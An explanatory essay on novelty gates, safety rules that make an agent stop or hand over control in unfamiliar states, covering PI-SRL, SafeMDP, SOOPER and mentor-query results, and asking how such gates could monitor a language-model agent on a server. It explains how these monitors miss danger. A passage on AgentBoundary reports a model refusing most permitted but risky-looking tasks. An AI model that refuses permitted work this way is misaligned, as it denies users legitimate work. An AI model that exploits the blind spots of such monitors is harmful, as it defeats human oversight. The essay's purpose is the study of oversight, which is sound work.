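# Can distance from familiar experience warn a language-model agent of danger?

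## What a novelty gate is and what it takes for granted

A novelty gate is a safety rule for a machine that acts without a person approving each step. The rule compares the machine's current situation with a store of earlier ones, and the machine continues if the situation is close to any of them. If it is far from all of them, the machine switches to a more cautious procedure or stops and asks. The rule is based on the common idea that people get into trouble in unfamiliar situations. Machine-learning researchers study the detection part of this problem as out-of-distribution (OOD) detection. An input is OOD if it does not come from the distribution behind the reference data, and in-distribution (ID) if it does.

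How well the rule can work depends heavily on the machine. García and Fernández (2014), in *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning*, put a gate on a simulated car that had to learn to drive into a garage past an obstacle. The car moves at constant speed, so two coordinates and an angle describe its situation. Their learning algorithm, PI-SRL, switches the steering to a safe but mediocre controller whenever the car strays from familiar positions.

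Now suppose a language model with access to a company's server has been asked to free up disk space. It has listed some folders and read a few log files, and it is about to run a command that deletes a folder named "archive_old". It is hard to say whether this situation is close to anything the agent has met before, or even what "close" would mean here. Most of the problems with novelty gates for language-model agents start from this difficulty.

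### The five parts of a gate

An agent's state is everything about its present situation that affects what happens next. A gate needs a way to measure how far one state is from others and a way to act on the result. This involves five parts, and a designer can get each one wrong separately.

| Part | What it does | The car | The server agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representation | Puts the state into a form that a program can compare | Two coordinates and an angle | An embedding: the list of numbers by which a neural network represents the transcript |
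| Reference set | Fixes what counts as familiar | At most 207 stored positions, each with an action | Transcripts of earlier sessions that ended well |
| Distance | Gives the novelty score, which rises as the state departs from the reference set | Straight-line distance to the nearest stored position | Distance between embeddings, or a statistic that builds on it |
| Threshold | Turns the score into a yes or no | 0.01 | A value that lets, say, 95% of past sessions pass |
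| Fallback | Determines what happens after an alarm | The safe controller steers | The agent stops and asks an administrator |

The representation deserves the most suspicion, because a gate cannot react to anything the representation leaves out. If a second car is parked in front of the garage, the three numbers describing the first car don't change, so the gate raises no alarm and the cars collide.

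A gate's reference set can include everything familiar or only the experience that went well. *Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate that screens prompts on their way to a language model. Its reference set contains about 40,000 harmless prompts from public collections and no harmful ones. The choice is less obvious for image classifiers, because a classifier gets some of its own training images wrong. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) left those images out of a simple monitor's reference set, and the average share of errors the monitor caught rose from 0.75 to 0.77. The gain is small, but the same reasoning applies to agents, because a session in which the agent nearly wiped a disk is also familiar experience.

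The car's threshold is based on how the car moves. It is the average distance between consecutive states when the safe controller drives. A transcript has no comparable measure, so a designer has to calibrate the threshold on examples.

*Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018) says that flagging an unusual input allows a person to step in or the system to proceed under a more conservative policy. The car has such a fallback policy, but a server agent usually has nothing equivalent, because no simple program can safely finish an arbitrary task in its place. *GEM* (Wu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) presents a gate for agents that operate phones and computers through the screen, in which an alarm ends the task and alerts the user.

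### What an alarm might mean

An alarm means only that the input is unusual, but whoever installed the gate probably wants to know whether the agent is about to fail or do harm.

Whether an input is unusual depends only on the reference set, but whether the agent is likely to fail on it depends on the agent. A better model will handle situations in which the old one failed, even though the reference set stays the same. Guérin and colleagues make this precise for a classifier *f*. Its scope is the set of inputs *x* for which its answer *f(x)* is correct. An ideal monitor rejects exactly the inputs outside that scope, whereas an ideal out-of-distribution (OOD) detector rejects exactly the inputs outside the in-distribution domain. Because the scope and the domain only partly overlap, even a perfect OOD detector would accept some familiar inputs that the classifier gets wrong and reject some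 new ones that it gets right.

Guérin and colleagues also doubt that the in-distribution domain has a definite boundary. In one of their examples, doubling the brightness of the test images lowers a classifier's accuracy from about 94% to 80%. The definition doesn't determine whether the brightened images are still in distribution, but anyone with the correct labels can count the classifier's errors.

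Researchers often justify OOD detectors as a way to catch wrong predictions but test only whether they detect a shift in the data, a practice that *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) criticizes. *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) reports that, in several recent comparisons, methods tuned for OOD detection generally fell short at detecting failures. In robotics, Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) also object, in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, that pure OOD detectors fire on any novel situation, including those the robot can handle. Their detector raises an alarm only when the robot's recent observations look unfamiliar and the actions it proposes are also highly uncertain.

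Predicting harm takes a further step beyond predicting failure, because an agent can fail without doing harm and can do harm by succeeding. If the server agent mistypes the folder's name, the command returns an error and nothing happens. If it deletes the right folder, and that folder held the only copy of the customer records, it has succeeded at its task and destroyed the records. *AgentBoundary* (Yang, Mi and colleagues, 2026) therefore scores task completion and safety separately. Each test has four versions of one workflow with the same tools: ordinary permitted work, permitted work that looks risky, forbidden work that looks routine, and openly harmful work. GPT-5.5 blocked 99.5% of the forbidden tasks that looked routine but completed only 28.7% of the permitted tasks that looked risky, so a system can be very good at avoiding harm and still stop much legitimate work.

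Published gates tend to define harm or failure as a kind of novelty. Ganguly and colleagues do this for harm by holding that adversarial prompts are "by definition" out-of-distribution (OOD). Wu and colleagues do it for failure by counting an instruction as OOD if it calls for a function the device lacks or exceeds the agent's abilities. Either definition may be a fair approximation in its own setting, but that has to be shown with evidence.

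### Where danger has to fall

Familiarity and safety can combine in four ways, all of them common in daily life.

| | Safe | Dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | Making tea in one's own kitchen | Driving home half asleep on a road one drives every day |
| Novel | Reading in a café one has never visited | Eating a wild mushroom one cannot identify |

A novelty gate lets familiar cases through and stops novel ones, whether they are safe or dangerous. It is therefore the right rule only if danger occurs mainly in novel cases. García and Fernández assume an extreme version of this for their car, that no known state is an error state.

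How useful the gate is depends on how many dangerous steps are also novel. Suppose the server agent takes 1,000 steps, of which 50 are novel and 20 are dangerous. If danger is unrelated to novelty, the gate will on average catch one dangerous step and miss 19, and stopping 50 steps at random would do just as well. If 18 of the 20 dangerous steps are novel, the gate will catch those 18 and make 32 needless stops, which most companies would accept. The gate's threshold and the number of alarms are the same in both cases.

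### Why a transcript has no ready-made distance

The distance between two states of the car can be calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared differences in their coordinates and angles. A rule for measuring the distance between states is called a state metric. It is meaningful for a gate if similar actions are appropriate in nearby states and have similar consequences.

The server agent's state contains far more. In *STAPO* (2026), a method for training language-model agents, the prompt at each step contains a system prompt with general rules, the goal of the task, the history of earlier observations and actions, and the current observation. *Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents* (Chittepu, Addanki and colleagues, 2026) notes that agents commonly treat this whole history as a proxy for the state. This has the advantage of discarding nothing from the interaction,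 but the actual state also includes the files, accounts and tools in the agent's environment. Both *AgentBoundary* and *SALT* (2025), another training method, distinguish the true state of the environment from the text that the agent observes.

Text is also discrete. A car can move continuously from one position to another, and the right steering angle usually changes gradually along the way, but there are no intermediate commands between "delete the staging database" and "delete the production database". (Staging is the practice copy on which engineers try out changes; production is the one customers use.) Counting the words that differ is a valid metric in the mathematical sense, but it puts these two commands very close together and puts a politely reworded version of the harmless one far from the original.

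Looking for exact matches instead of measuring distance doesn't help much, because long histories rarely recur. He, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchy-of-Groups Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks*, trained small language-model agents by running each task eight times from the same starting point. In WebShop, a simulated shopping site, 90% of steps shared their current state with at least one other step. When the four preceding states also had to match, the share fell to 9%. The corresponding share in ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, was 19%. These were repeated attempts at one task by one model in a toy environment, so histories on a real server presumably recur even less.

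Exact matching goes wrong even when it compares only the current observation. Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *BiPACE*, grouped ALFWorld steps by identical observation and found that, early in training, 34.2% of the groups held only one step. Observations that differ only in surface form land in different groups even when they lead to the same future, so a gate that uses exact matching would treat each one as new.

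Much of a transcript also has little bearing on what the agent should do next. Chittepu and colleagues searched for short programs that keep only the information an agent needs for later steps. The best of these programs cut the model's input by up to 71% in ALFWorld and 57% in ScienceWorld, a text game about school science, with no detectable loss of success. A distance between full transcripts would include differences in this unneeded text.

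Theorists have defined a suitable distance, the bisimulation metric, which puts two states close together when they bring similar immediate rewards and lead to similar further states. Computing it directly requires knowing how the environment responds to actions and what each outcome is worth, and anyone who knew that about the server would have little need for a novelty gate. Wang and colleagues instead use the angle between the model's internal representations of two states. Experiments are needed to show whether such learned distances track danger.

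Missing facts are a worse problem because better handling of text can't supply them. Whether deleting "archive_old" is safe may depend on the agent's permissions, on whether a backup exists, or on whether the server is live, and the transcript may contain none of this. Yang and colleagues note that an initial instruction can leave unspecified which resource is involved, what authorization applies and where the action will take effect. For example, a live server and a practice copy may have returned identical text so far. Any distance between them computed from that text is zero, so the gate must treat them alike, even though the command would be harmless on the practice copy and disastrous on the live server.

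The agent can narrow this gap by gathering information before it acts. For example, if it checks for a backup before deleting, the transcript will include the result. But the distance metric must then give that one line more weight than the thousands of lines around it, and an off-the-shelf metric may not do this.

### Reading the scores: AUROC and FPR@95

Tests of novelty scores usually report two numbers, one of which is easy to misread. Suppose a gate scores ten commands, five harmless and five harmful, and gives less familiar commands higher scores.

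| Novelty score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command | harmless | harmless | harmless | harmless | harmful | harmful | harmful | harmless | harmful | harmful |

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful command scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. The five harmful and five harmless commands form 25 pairs. The harmful command scores higher in 22 of them, so the AUROC is 22/25, or 0.88. In the other three, the harmless command at 8 scores higher than the harmful ones at 5, 6 and 7. Guessing gives 0.5, and a value below 0.5 means that harmful commands tend to look more familiar than harmless ones. A pure test of novelty uses OOD and ID items in place of harmful and harmless ones.

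AUROC summarizes performance across all possible thresholds, but a working gate uses only one. FPR@95, the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate, sets the threshold where the gate gets 95% of one class right and reports the error rate on the other class. Papers differ on which class has to be 95% right, so the same scores can give two different values of FPR@95. With only five commands in each class, 95% has to mean all five. To stop every harmful command, the gate must raise an alarm at scores of 5 and above. It then also stops one of the five harmless commands, the one at 8, so FPR@95 is 20%. To let every harmless command pass, the gate must raise an alarm only above 8. It then misses three of the five harmful commands, those at 5, 6 and 7, so FPR@95 is 60%.

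Both conventions have a long history. Hendrycks and colleagues treat anomalous items as the positive class, while *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) treats normal items as the positive class. *Trust The Typical* uses FPR@95 for the share of safe prompts wrongly flagged when the gate catches 95% of harmful ones, whereas *GEM* uses it for the share of out-of-distribution tasks wrongly accepted when 95% of familiar tasks pass.

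Ganguly and colleagues report an FPR@95 of 2.0% on OffensEval, a collection of offensive language, meaning that 2 in 100 safe prompts set off a false alarm. Wu and colleagues report 31.75% to 48.92% for the best earlier methods on screen-operating agents, meaning that roughly a third to a half of the unfamiliar tasks would have gone ahead. Those are missed alarms, not false ones, so the two results should not be compared.

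Neither AUROC nor FPR@95 reflects how rare harm is in practice. If one prompt in a thousand is harmful, a false-alarm rate of 2.0% produces about twenty false alarms for each true alarm.

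## How the gate works when the state is a few numbers

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error, guided by numerical rewards. It usually finds out which states are dangerous by entering them, and may crash a helicopter that way. García and Fernández designed PI-SRL (Policy Improvement through Safe Reinforcement Learning) to avoid most of these accidents. In unfamiliar states, a safe but mediocre controller, called the baseline, takes over.

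### The case base and the risk function

PI-SRL's reference set is a list called the case base. Each case contains a state *s*, an action *a* for that state, and a value *V(s)*, which estimates the total reward from there onward. In a new state, the algorithm finds the nearest stored state by Euclidean (straight-line) distance. If that distance is less than a threshold θ, the new state counts as known and its risk is 0; otherwise it counts as unknown and its risk is 1. Since θ is the baseline's average step, a known state lies within about one step of a stored one.

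This calculation doesn't refer to walls or crashes, which García and Fernández regard as an advantage. They compare PI-SRL with an earlier method that estimates the probability of reaching an error state, one that ends the run with damage. That method has to reach error states repeatedly before its estimates are accurate, and in one of the experiments failures were too rare for it to learn the risk. Distance from past experience can be calculated before the first accident, which is probably the best argument for a novelty gate.

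### Copying the baseline and then improving on it

The case base starts empty, so at first every state is unknown and the baseline chooses every action. Whenever the baseline acts in an unknown state, the algorithm stores the state and the action as a new case. In known states it repeats the action of the nearest case. The simulated car hits nothing during this stage, and after 40 to 50 parking attempts the stored cases cover almost every step.

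The distance check matters even when the agent only copies the baseline. García and Fernández also tried recording everything the baseline did with a simulated helicopter. After 100 flights they had 600,000 cases, but a policy that copied the nearest case crashed continually. They think that small copying errors added up until the helicopter was far from every case, and the nearest one was then a poor guide to what to do. PI-SRL lets the baseline act when the helicopter is that far from known cases, and stores what it does. The helicopter then flew without crashing, using a case base capped at 49,735 cases.

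The cap on stored cases depends on how much the baseline's runs vary. García and Fernández run the baseline several times and, at each step, find the largest distance between the first run and any other. They divide each distance by θ and round down. The cap is the sum of these results plus the number of steps in a run. If all runs are identical, one run's worth of cases is enough. When the case base exceeds the cap, the algorithm deletes the cases it has used least.

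In the second stage, the algorithm looks for better actions. In a known state, it takes the stored action and adds random noise from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. A larger σ tends to move the action further from the stored one, so σ sets the level of risk. In an unknown state, the baseline controls the car until the car returns to a known state.

The algorithm learns only from attempts whose total reward comes close to the best so far, with a margin of 5%. It adds the unknown states from such an attempt to the case base, which makes them known. It also replaces a stored action with the noisy version if the following quantity is positive:

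δ = *r* + γ*V(s′)* − *V(s)*

Here *r* is the immediate reward, *s′* is the next state, and γ is a discount factor that gives later rewards less weight. A positive δ means the action turned out better than the stored value predicted.

### A worked example

The car moves half a metre per step, so a threshold of 0.01 implies that its coordinates have been rescaled. Suppose the case base contains the rescaled state (0.400, 0.300, 0.260), with a steering action of 0.20 on a scale from −1 to 1 and a value of 2.0. The car's current state is (0.404, 0.303, 0.260). The distance between the two states is √(0.004² + 0.003² + 0²) = 0.005, which is below 0.01, so the current state counts as known.

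With σ = 0.09, the noise might be +0.07, so the car steers at 0.27. It receives the usual reward of −0.1 for a step and reaches a state with a value of 2.3. With γ set to 1 for simplicity, δ = −0.1 + 2.3 − 2.0 = 0.2. If the whole attempt goes well, 0.27 will replace 0.20 in the case base.

A few noisy turns later, the car is at (0.440, 0.329, 0.300) and the nearest stored state is (0.428, 0.320, 0.300). The distance is √(0.012² + 0.009² + 0²) = 0.015, so the state is unknown and the baseline steers.

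A wall just ahead would not change either result. The gate checks where the car is but not where the noisy action will take it, so a car in a known state next to a wall can hit the wall on its next step without triggering an alarm. García and Fernández suggest, as future work, a way to detect known states that can lead directly to an error state.

The rescaling also determines how much a difference in angle counts relative to a difference in position, so someone has to decide which differences matter even when the state is only three numbers.

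### Results in four simulated tasks

García and Fernández tested PI-SRL on four tasks, all in simulation.

| Task | State variables | θ | Maximum cases | Failures while exploring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parking a car | 3 | 0.01 | 207 | None at σ = 9×10⁻⁴; a mean of 78.8 collisions in 500 trials at σ = 9×10⁻² |
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 4 | 0.02 | 12,572 | At σ = 9×10⁻⁵, 126 in the first 4,000 trials and 117 in the last 8,000 |
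| Hovering a helicopter | 12 | 0.3 | 49,735 | None up to σ = 9×10⁻⁴; a few crashes at σ = 9×10⁻³ |
| Running a company (SIMBA) | 12 | 100 | 513 | None up to σ = 9; a few bankruptcies at σ = 90 |

The car earned its highest total reward at σ = 9×10⁻², where it crashed in about one trial in six. It could crash that often and still score well because a collision lost it only 1 point, the same as ten ordinary steps, while parking earned up to 10. Over 500 trials the car averaged about 6.1 points per trial, against 4.75 for the baseline. At σ = 9×10⁻⁴ it had no collisions but did little better than the baseline. At σ = 9×10⁻¹, collisions rose sharply and the reward fell. The user therefore still had to trade safety against learning when setting σ.

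In the pole task, a trial fails if the pole tilts more than twelve degrees or the cart moves more than 2.4 metres from the centre of the track. The failure rate more than halved after the first 4,000 trials. García and Fernández say this happened because the reward is highest when the pole is upright and the cart is centred, so the known states gradually contract towards that position and away from failure.

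Something similar happens with the helicopter. Twelve variables describe its velocity, position, rotation and orientation, and it crashes if, for example, it drifts more than 20 metres from its target. The reward favours hovering at the target, and the known states lie well inside the crash limits from the start. PI-SRL earned slightly less reward than the winner of the helicopter event in a 2009 reinforcement-learning competition, but it crashed significantly less often.

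In SIMBA, the algorithm runs a virtual company against five hand-coded competitors. It reads variables such as material costs and sets ten others, including the selling price and the advertising budget. A company goes bankrupt when its losses exceed 10% of its net assets. Here too, the noise level with the highest reward produced some failures.

The car had the fewest variables, but its layout was less favourable because the shortest routes pass close to the obstacle. The baseline takes a long detour around the upper side. In one run at high σ, the algorithm found a tighter path on that side, then a shorter one around the lower side. By trial 200 it had deleted its cases for the original detour. The gate would then have treated the cautious route as unknown and the riskier shortcut as known.

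So in these tasks, whether pursuing reward led towards the error states or away from them mattered more than the number of variables, which doesn't explain the failures.

### What has to be true for this to work

García and Fernández call a stored policy safe if, starting from any known state, it leads only to other known states and never to damage. They also assume that no known state is an error state. This is a strong assumption, because a state counts as known if it is within θ of a stored state, even if the car has never been there. If the obstacle comes within θ of the baseline's route, some known states are collisions. They acknowledge that failures are unavoidable if the known region directly borders the error states.

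The baseline must demonstrate the task safely and help when exploration has taken the system into an unfamiliar state. The second task is harder because the baseline might never have entered such a state by itself. García and Fernández expect its actions to be safer than random exploration, but they don't expect it to know the best action in every state.

PI-SRL also learned a nearly optimal policy when its second stage started from a case base whose policy occasionally crashed the helicopter, though it crashed more often along the way. When the starting policy crashed on almost every flight, PI-SRL improved somewhat and then stopped improving. So the method can tolerate some bad experience in the reference set, at least if the algorithm can crash in simulation and try again.

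PI-SRL also assumes that nearby states call for similar actions and that similar actions in similar states have similar effects. The Lipschitz condition makes this kind of assumption precise by limiting how fast consequences can change with distance. These assumptions suit a car in an open area, but near the obstacle a centimetre can be the difference between passing it and hitting it.

Finally, the gate works only if Euclidean distance measures the right kind of similarity. García and Fernández say that it isn't particularly suitable for many problems, and they chose only tasks in which other researchers had already used it successfully. That was reasonable for testing an exploration method, but the four tasks therefore show how well a gate can work with a good distance measure and provide almost no evidence about how often such a measure will be available.

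### When the steering became less reliable

One of the car experiments shows how a gate can fail even when the learner takes no risks. The algorithm built its case base while the simulated steering had a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1. García and Fernández then raised the standard deviation to 0.3 and set σ to 0, so the algorithm added no exploratory noise. With σ at 0, the car had not collided under the original steering error. Under the larger error it kept hitting the wall, and with even more error it collided in every attempt.

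The assumption that similar actions in similar states have similar effects no longer held. The stored actions were the same as before, but they now sent the car to a much wider range of places, so the stored policy no longer kept it within known, safe states.

The gate could not detect the change directly, because steering reliability isn't one of the three numbers that describe the state. It reacted only after the car had strayed. By then it may have been too late for the baseline to help, or the baseline may itself have been unsafe with such loose steering. The collisions alone don't show which was the main problem.

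Oddly, the car's reward rose slightly in this test. The looser steering sometimes put the car on a better route, and the algorithm stored the new states the car reached there.

### Raising the alarm earlier

An alarm can also come too late when the controls work normally. García and Fernández (2019), in *Probabilistic Policy Reuse for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a helicopter that is already about to crash when it enters an unknown state. Handing control to the baseline then only postpones the accident. Their revised algorithm, PR-SRL, replaces the jump from 0 to 1 with a smooth curve:

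risk = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)), where *z* = *k*(*d*/θ − 1) + 1

*d* is the distance to the nearest case, and *k* controls how steep the curve is. (The formula printed in the paper has the opposite sign on the final 1, but the paper's explanation and results fit the version here.) The risk is now the probability that the baseline chooses the next action. With *k* = 6, this probability is 0.7% at a stored state, 12% at half the threshold distance, 73% at the threshold and 98% at one and a half times the threshold. With *k* = 1, the baseline acts half the time even at a stored state.

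In the helicopter task, PR-SRL with *k* = 6 had no crashes in 5,000 flights, averaged over ten runs, and earned about as much reward as PI-SRL. The lower values of *k* that García and Fernández tried also prevented crashes but earned less. At *k* = 12, where the curve is closer to the old jump, crashes returned. Bankruptcies in SIMBA followed the same pattern.

The improvement comes from being more careful in familiar states. The final 1 in the formula shifts the curve towards the stored cases, so the baseline takes over earlier. At *k* = 12, this shift reduced the number of unknown states in which the helicopter explored from about 122 to 47 per flight of 6,000 steps. It also increased the number of known states in which the baseline acted from about 483 to 739. Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends on the effect of a baseline action. In a simulated helicopter it reduces performance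 a little, but in a system where the fallback is to ask a person, it would take up that person's time.

PR-SRL still depends on its baseline. When García and Fernández gave it baseline controllers that crashed, it crashed too, though much less often than PI-SRL. In *Teaching a humanoid robot to walk faster through Safe Reinforcement Learning*, García and Shafie (2020) used the method outside simulation, on a real NAO humanoid. The robot learned faster and fell less often during learning than it did with the comparison algorithms.

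### Measuring distance from danger instead

Other researchers also use similarity, but compare the current state with dangerous states instead of familiar ones. *Safe reinforcement learning using risk mapping by similarity* (2019) infers the risk of a new state from its similarity to states already known to be risky. *Enhance Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning with Contrastive Representation Learning* (2025) treats the current state as unsafe if its average distance to remembered unsafe states is small. *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (2025) trains a model to learn a probability distribution over the agent's distance from a state that incurs a cost.

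These methods can raise an alarm in a familiar place near a known danger, which PI-SRL cannot do. However, they need examples of danger to learn from, and they can miss a new kind of danger that doesn't resemble those examples. A gate based on distance from safe experience has at least some chance of detecting it.

### Recent successors in control

PI-SRL is an example of a wider engineering pattern called the Simplex architecture. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes a high-performance controller without safety guarantees that runs alongside a simple, safe one, and a monitor that switches control between them. Engineers have to design the switching rule for each system, and distance from past experience is only one possible basis for it.

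Saxena and Scheinker (2026) still use distance in their design for particle accelerators, described in *Mahalanobis-Guided Latent OOD Detection for Hybrid ES-DRL Control in Time-Varying Systems*. They simulate a beam whose shape depends on 22 magnets. Under normal conditions, a learned controller adjusts the magnets quickly. The fallback is a slower method that makes small changes guided by the measured beam quality, so it needs no model of the accelerator.

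A neural network compresses the beam's profile from 16,000 numbers to three. The gate then calculates the Mahalanobis distance, which rescales each direction by how much the reference data vary in it. In this setup the three numbers should follow a standard bell curve, so the Mahalanobis distance equals the Euclidean distance from the centre.

Saxena and Scheinker moved one magnet by up to a metre. The distance was roughly 2 to 4 for most normal profiles and rose to about 5 to 6 for the most disturbed ones. The network had no information about the magnet's position, but the movement changed the beam enough to alter the three numbers. In contrast to the car's loose steering, this case shows that a gate can respond early to a hidden change if the change affects what the gate measures before it causes harm. But the gap between normal and disturbed profiles is fairly narrow, and Saxena and Scheinker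 treat the threshold as something to calibrate.

Work on robots with cameras extends this approach to states that come from learned features. *PROOF* (2026) gives a legged robot a fallback for when its depth-camera features are uncertain. *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026) uses a humanoid's control network to measure how far the robot is from its training states.

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) makes a bigger change. It keeps the safe baseline but replaces the nearest-neighbour test with a prediction of cost. Its algorithm, SOOPER, adds up the cost so far, the predicted cost of taking the proposed action and then following the baseline, and a penalty for uncertainty in that prediction. If the sum reaches a fixed budget, the baseline acts instead. SOOPER estimates the uncertainty from the disagreement among several neural networks that predict how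 the system will move.

Suppose the budget is 10, the cost so far is 4 and the predicted further cost is 3, ignoring discounting. With an uncertainty penalty of 2, the total is 9 and the proposed action goes ahead. In a less familiar state the penalty might be 5, which brings the total to 12 and triggers the baseline. The baseline would also take over in a very familiar state with a penalty of 0.5 if the predicted further cost were 7. PI-SRL would raise no alarm there, because it doesn't predict costs.

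The proof that SOOPER stays within its budget with high probability requires a safe baseline, well-calibrated uncertainty and known limits on how sharply costs and motion can change. Wendl and colleagues also tested SOOPER on a real remote-controlled race car that had to get past three tyres to reach a goal. Over five training runs, the car ended with about twice the baseline's reward and stayed within its safety limit throughout. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) take a related approach in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*. They require an action plan to be safe under several sampled models of the system at once, and they limit how far exploration can go into states where the models are uncertain.

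## The condition that ties distance to danger

PI-SRL treats a state as safe if it lies within about one step of a stored state. This works only if states that close together are similarly safe. Every distance-based gate depends on a similar assumption.

### From a safety margin to a safe radius

Suppose a number *r(s)* measures how safe a state *s* is, and *s* counts as safe when *r(s)* is at least some threshold *h*. The function *r* is Lipschitz continuous with constant *L* if, for any two states,

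|*r(s)* − *r(s′)*| ≤ *L* · *d(s, s′)*

So *L* limits how much safety can change per unit of distance. Now take a known state *s′* that clears the threshold by a margin *m*, so that *r(s′)* = *h* + *m*. For any state *s* at distance *d* from it,

*r(s)* ≥ *h* + *m* − *L* · *d*

The right-hand side is at least *h* when *d* ≤ *m*/*L*, so every state within *m*/*L* of *s′* is safe, even if nobody has ever visited it.

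For a car that moves without turning, *r* could be the clearance to the nearest obstacle in metres. Moving the car by a centimetre changes the clearance by at most a centimetre, so *L* = 1. If the car needs 0.20 m of clearance and a stored position has 0.70 m, every position within 0.50 m of it is safe. If the stored position has 0.21 m, the safe radius is 0.01 m.

PI-SRL uses the same radius θ around every stored state, which assumes that each state has a margin of at least *L*θ. It never measures the margins, so it cannot detect a stored state whose margin is smaller.

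Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, put the bound to work in an exploration algorithm, SafeMDP. They note that guaranteeing safety without prior knowledge is impossible if, for example, the safety function is discontinuous. Their agent knows where each action leads but not how safe each state is. It can take noisy safety measurements as it moves, and it starts from a few states that are known to be safe. A Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts an unknown function together with a range of uncertainty, supplies a cautious lower estimate *l(s′)* for each state. A new state *s* joins the safe set if some *s′* already in the set satisfies

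*l(s′)* − *L* · *d(s, s′)* ≥ *h*

This is the same bound with a pessimistic estimate in place of the true safety value. The agent then goes to an uncertain state inside the safe set and takes a measurement, which may let it add more states to the set. It has no backup controller, so it must also check that it can reach each new state and return through safe ones. Turchetta and colleagues prove that, if their assumptions about *r* hold, the agent will with high probability explore everything it can safely reach, to a chosen accuracy, without entering an unsafe state.

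In a test on a model of a 120 by 70 metre area of Mars, SafeMDP guided a simulated rover that could climb slopes of up to 30 degrees. The rover explored over 80% of the area it could safely reach and stayed out of a crater that it could not have left. With a version of SafeMDP that ignored the need to return, the rover soon got stuck.

The test is weaker evidence for the Lipschitz rule than it looks. The rover used the Gaussian process's uncertainty range to decide which moves were safe, and used *L* only to choose where to measure next. Turchetta and colleagues also used a narrower, less cautious range than their theorem requires.

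### Where the constant comes from

Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) examined the same shortcut in SafeOpt, a closely related family of algorithms that tune machines while trying only settings believed to be safe (*Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*). As far as they know, every earlier implementation replaced the proven uncertainty range with a rule of thumb, so the safety guarantee no longer holds. In their numerical experiments, the true function sometimes fell outside the rule-of-thumb range even in fairly easy cases.

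Using the proven range has a different problem. It requires an upper limit on how rough the unknown function is, and if that limit is wrong, the algorithm tries unsafe settings. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024), the full paper behind these results, concludes that it is unclear how an engineer could derive the limit in practice.

Fiedler and colleagues therefore propose an algorithm whose safety depends only on bounded measurement noise and a known Lipschitz constant. The constant might come from physical knowledge or a detailed simulation. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) argues in response that estimating a Lipschitz constant is about as hard as estimating the roughness limit.

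Data alone can't put an upper limit on *L*. The steepest change between any two observed states shows only that *L* is at least that large, since a steeper change could lie between observations. Geometry gives the constant for a car's clearance, but nothing comparable limits how fast the consequences of a server agent's command can change from one point of an embedding to the next.

### A mentor who can be asked

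In the cases so far, the agent or someone else could measure how safe an action was. An agent working on a server usually can't, because it learns whether a deletion was a disaster only by carrying it out. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) study an agent that never observes how safe its actions are and can only ask a mentor what to do.

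At each step *t*, the agent sees an input *x* that describes its situation, and either picks an action or asks the mentor. The payoff μ(*x*, *y*) of action *y* is the probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, given that none has happened yet. The product of the payoffs is the probability of getting through all *T* steps, so small risks compound. An agent with a payoff of 0.999 at every step has only a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 steps. Regret is the mentor's survival probability minus the agent's. Plaut and colleagues want both regret and the share of steps on which the agent asks to approach zero as *T* grows.

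For this the agent has to reuse old advice. Write π(*x*) for the mentor's action on input *x*. The assumption that Plaut and colleagues call local generalization is that, for all inputs *x* and *x′*,

|μ(*x*, π(*x*)) − μ(*x*, π(*x′*))| ≤ *L* · ‖*x* − *x′*‖

Both payoffs on the left are for the present input *x*, one for the action the mentor would choose now and the other for the action the mentor chose at *x′*. Under the inequality, reusing the earlier action lowers the payoff by at most *L* times the distance between *x* and *x′*. The situation itself may be dangerous, but how well the mentor's earlier action fits must change slowly with distance.

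The usual Lipschitz condition implies local generalization if the mentor always picks the best action. At *x′*, the mentor's action is at least as good as the action that would be best at *x*. Moving from *x′* to *x* changes each action's payoff by at most *L* times the distance. At *x*, the mentor's action from *x′* is therefore at most 2*L* times the distance worse than the best action, which is local generalization with constant 2*L*.

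### Why smoothness alone is not enough

Plaut and colleagues prove that, even with local generalization, any agent that asks for help on a vanishing share of steps has worst cases in which regret approaches 1, meaning that the mentor is certain to survive and the agent is nearly certain to fail. This holds even if the agent knows *L* and all the inputs in advance.

The proof divides the inputs, numbers between 0 and 1, into many equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other carries a small risk that is highest in the middle and zero at the edges. Because both actions are safe at the edges, the right action in one section gives no clue about the next, so the agent has to guess in any section where it hasn't asked.

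Suppose, as an invented example, that there are a million steps, 10,000 sections, 1,000 questions and *L* = 1. At least 9,000 sections never get a question, and the agent guesses wrong in about half of them, making roughly 450,000 mistakes. The average risk per mistake is only 1 in 40,000, but the risks add up to about 11.25, so the chance of survival is about *e*^(−11.25), or 1 in 77,000.

Each mistake here does little harm, as local generalization implies, but the agent still fails because the mentor's policy is too complicated to learn from so few answers. Plaut and colleagues therefore add a second assumption, that the mentor's policy comes from a known class that is learnable in a standard sense.

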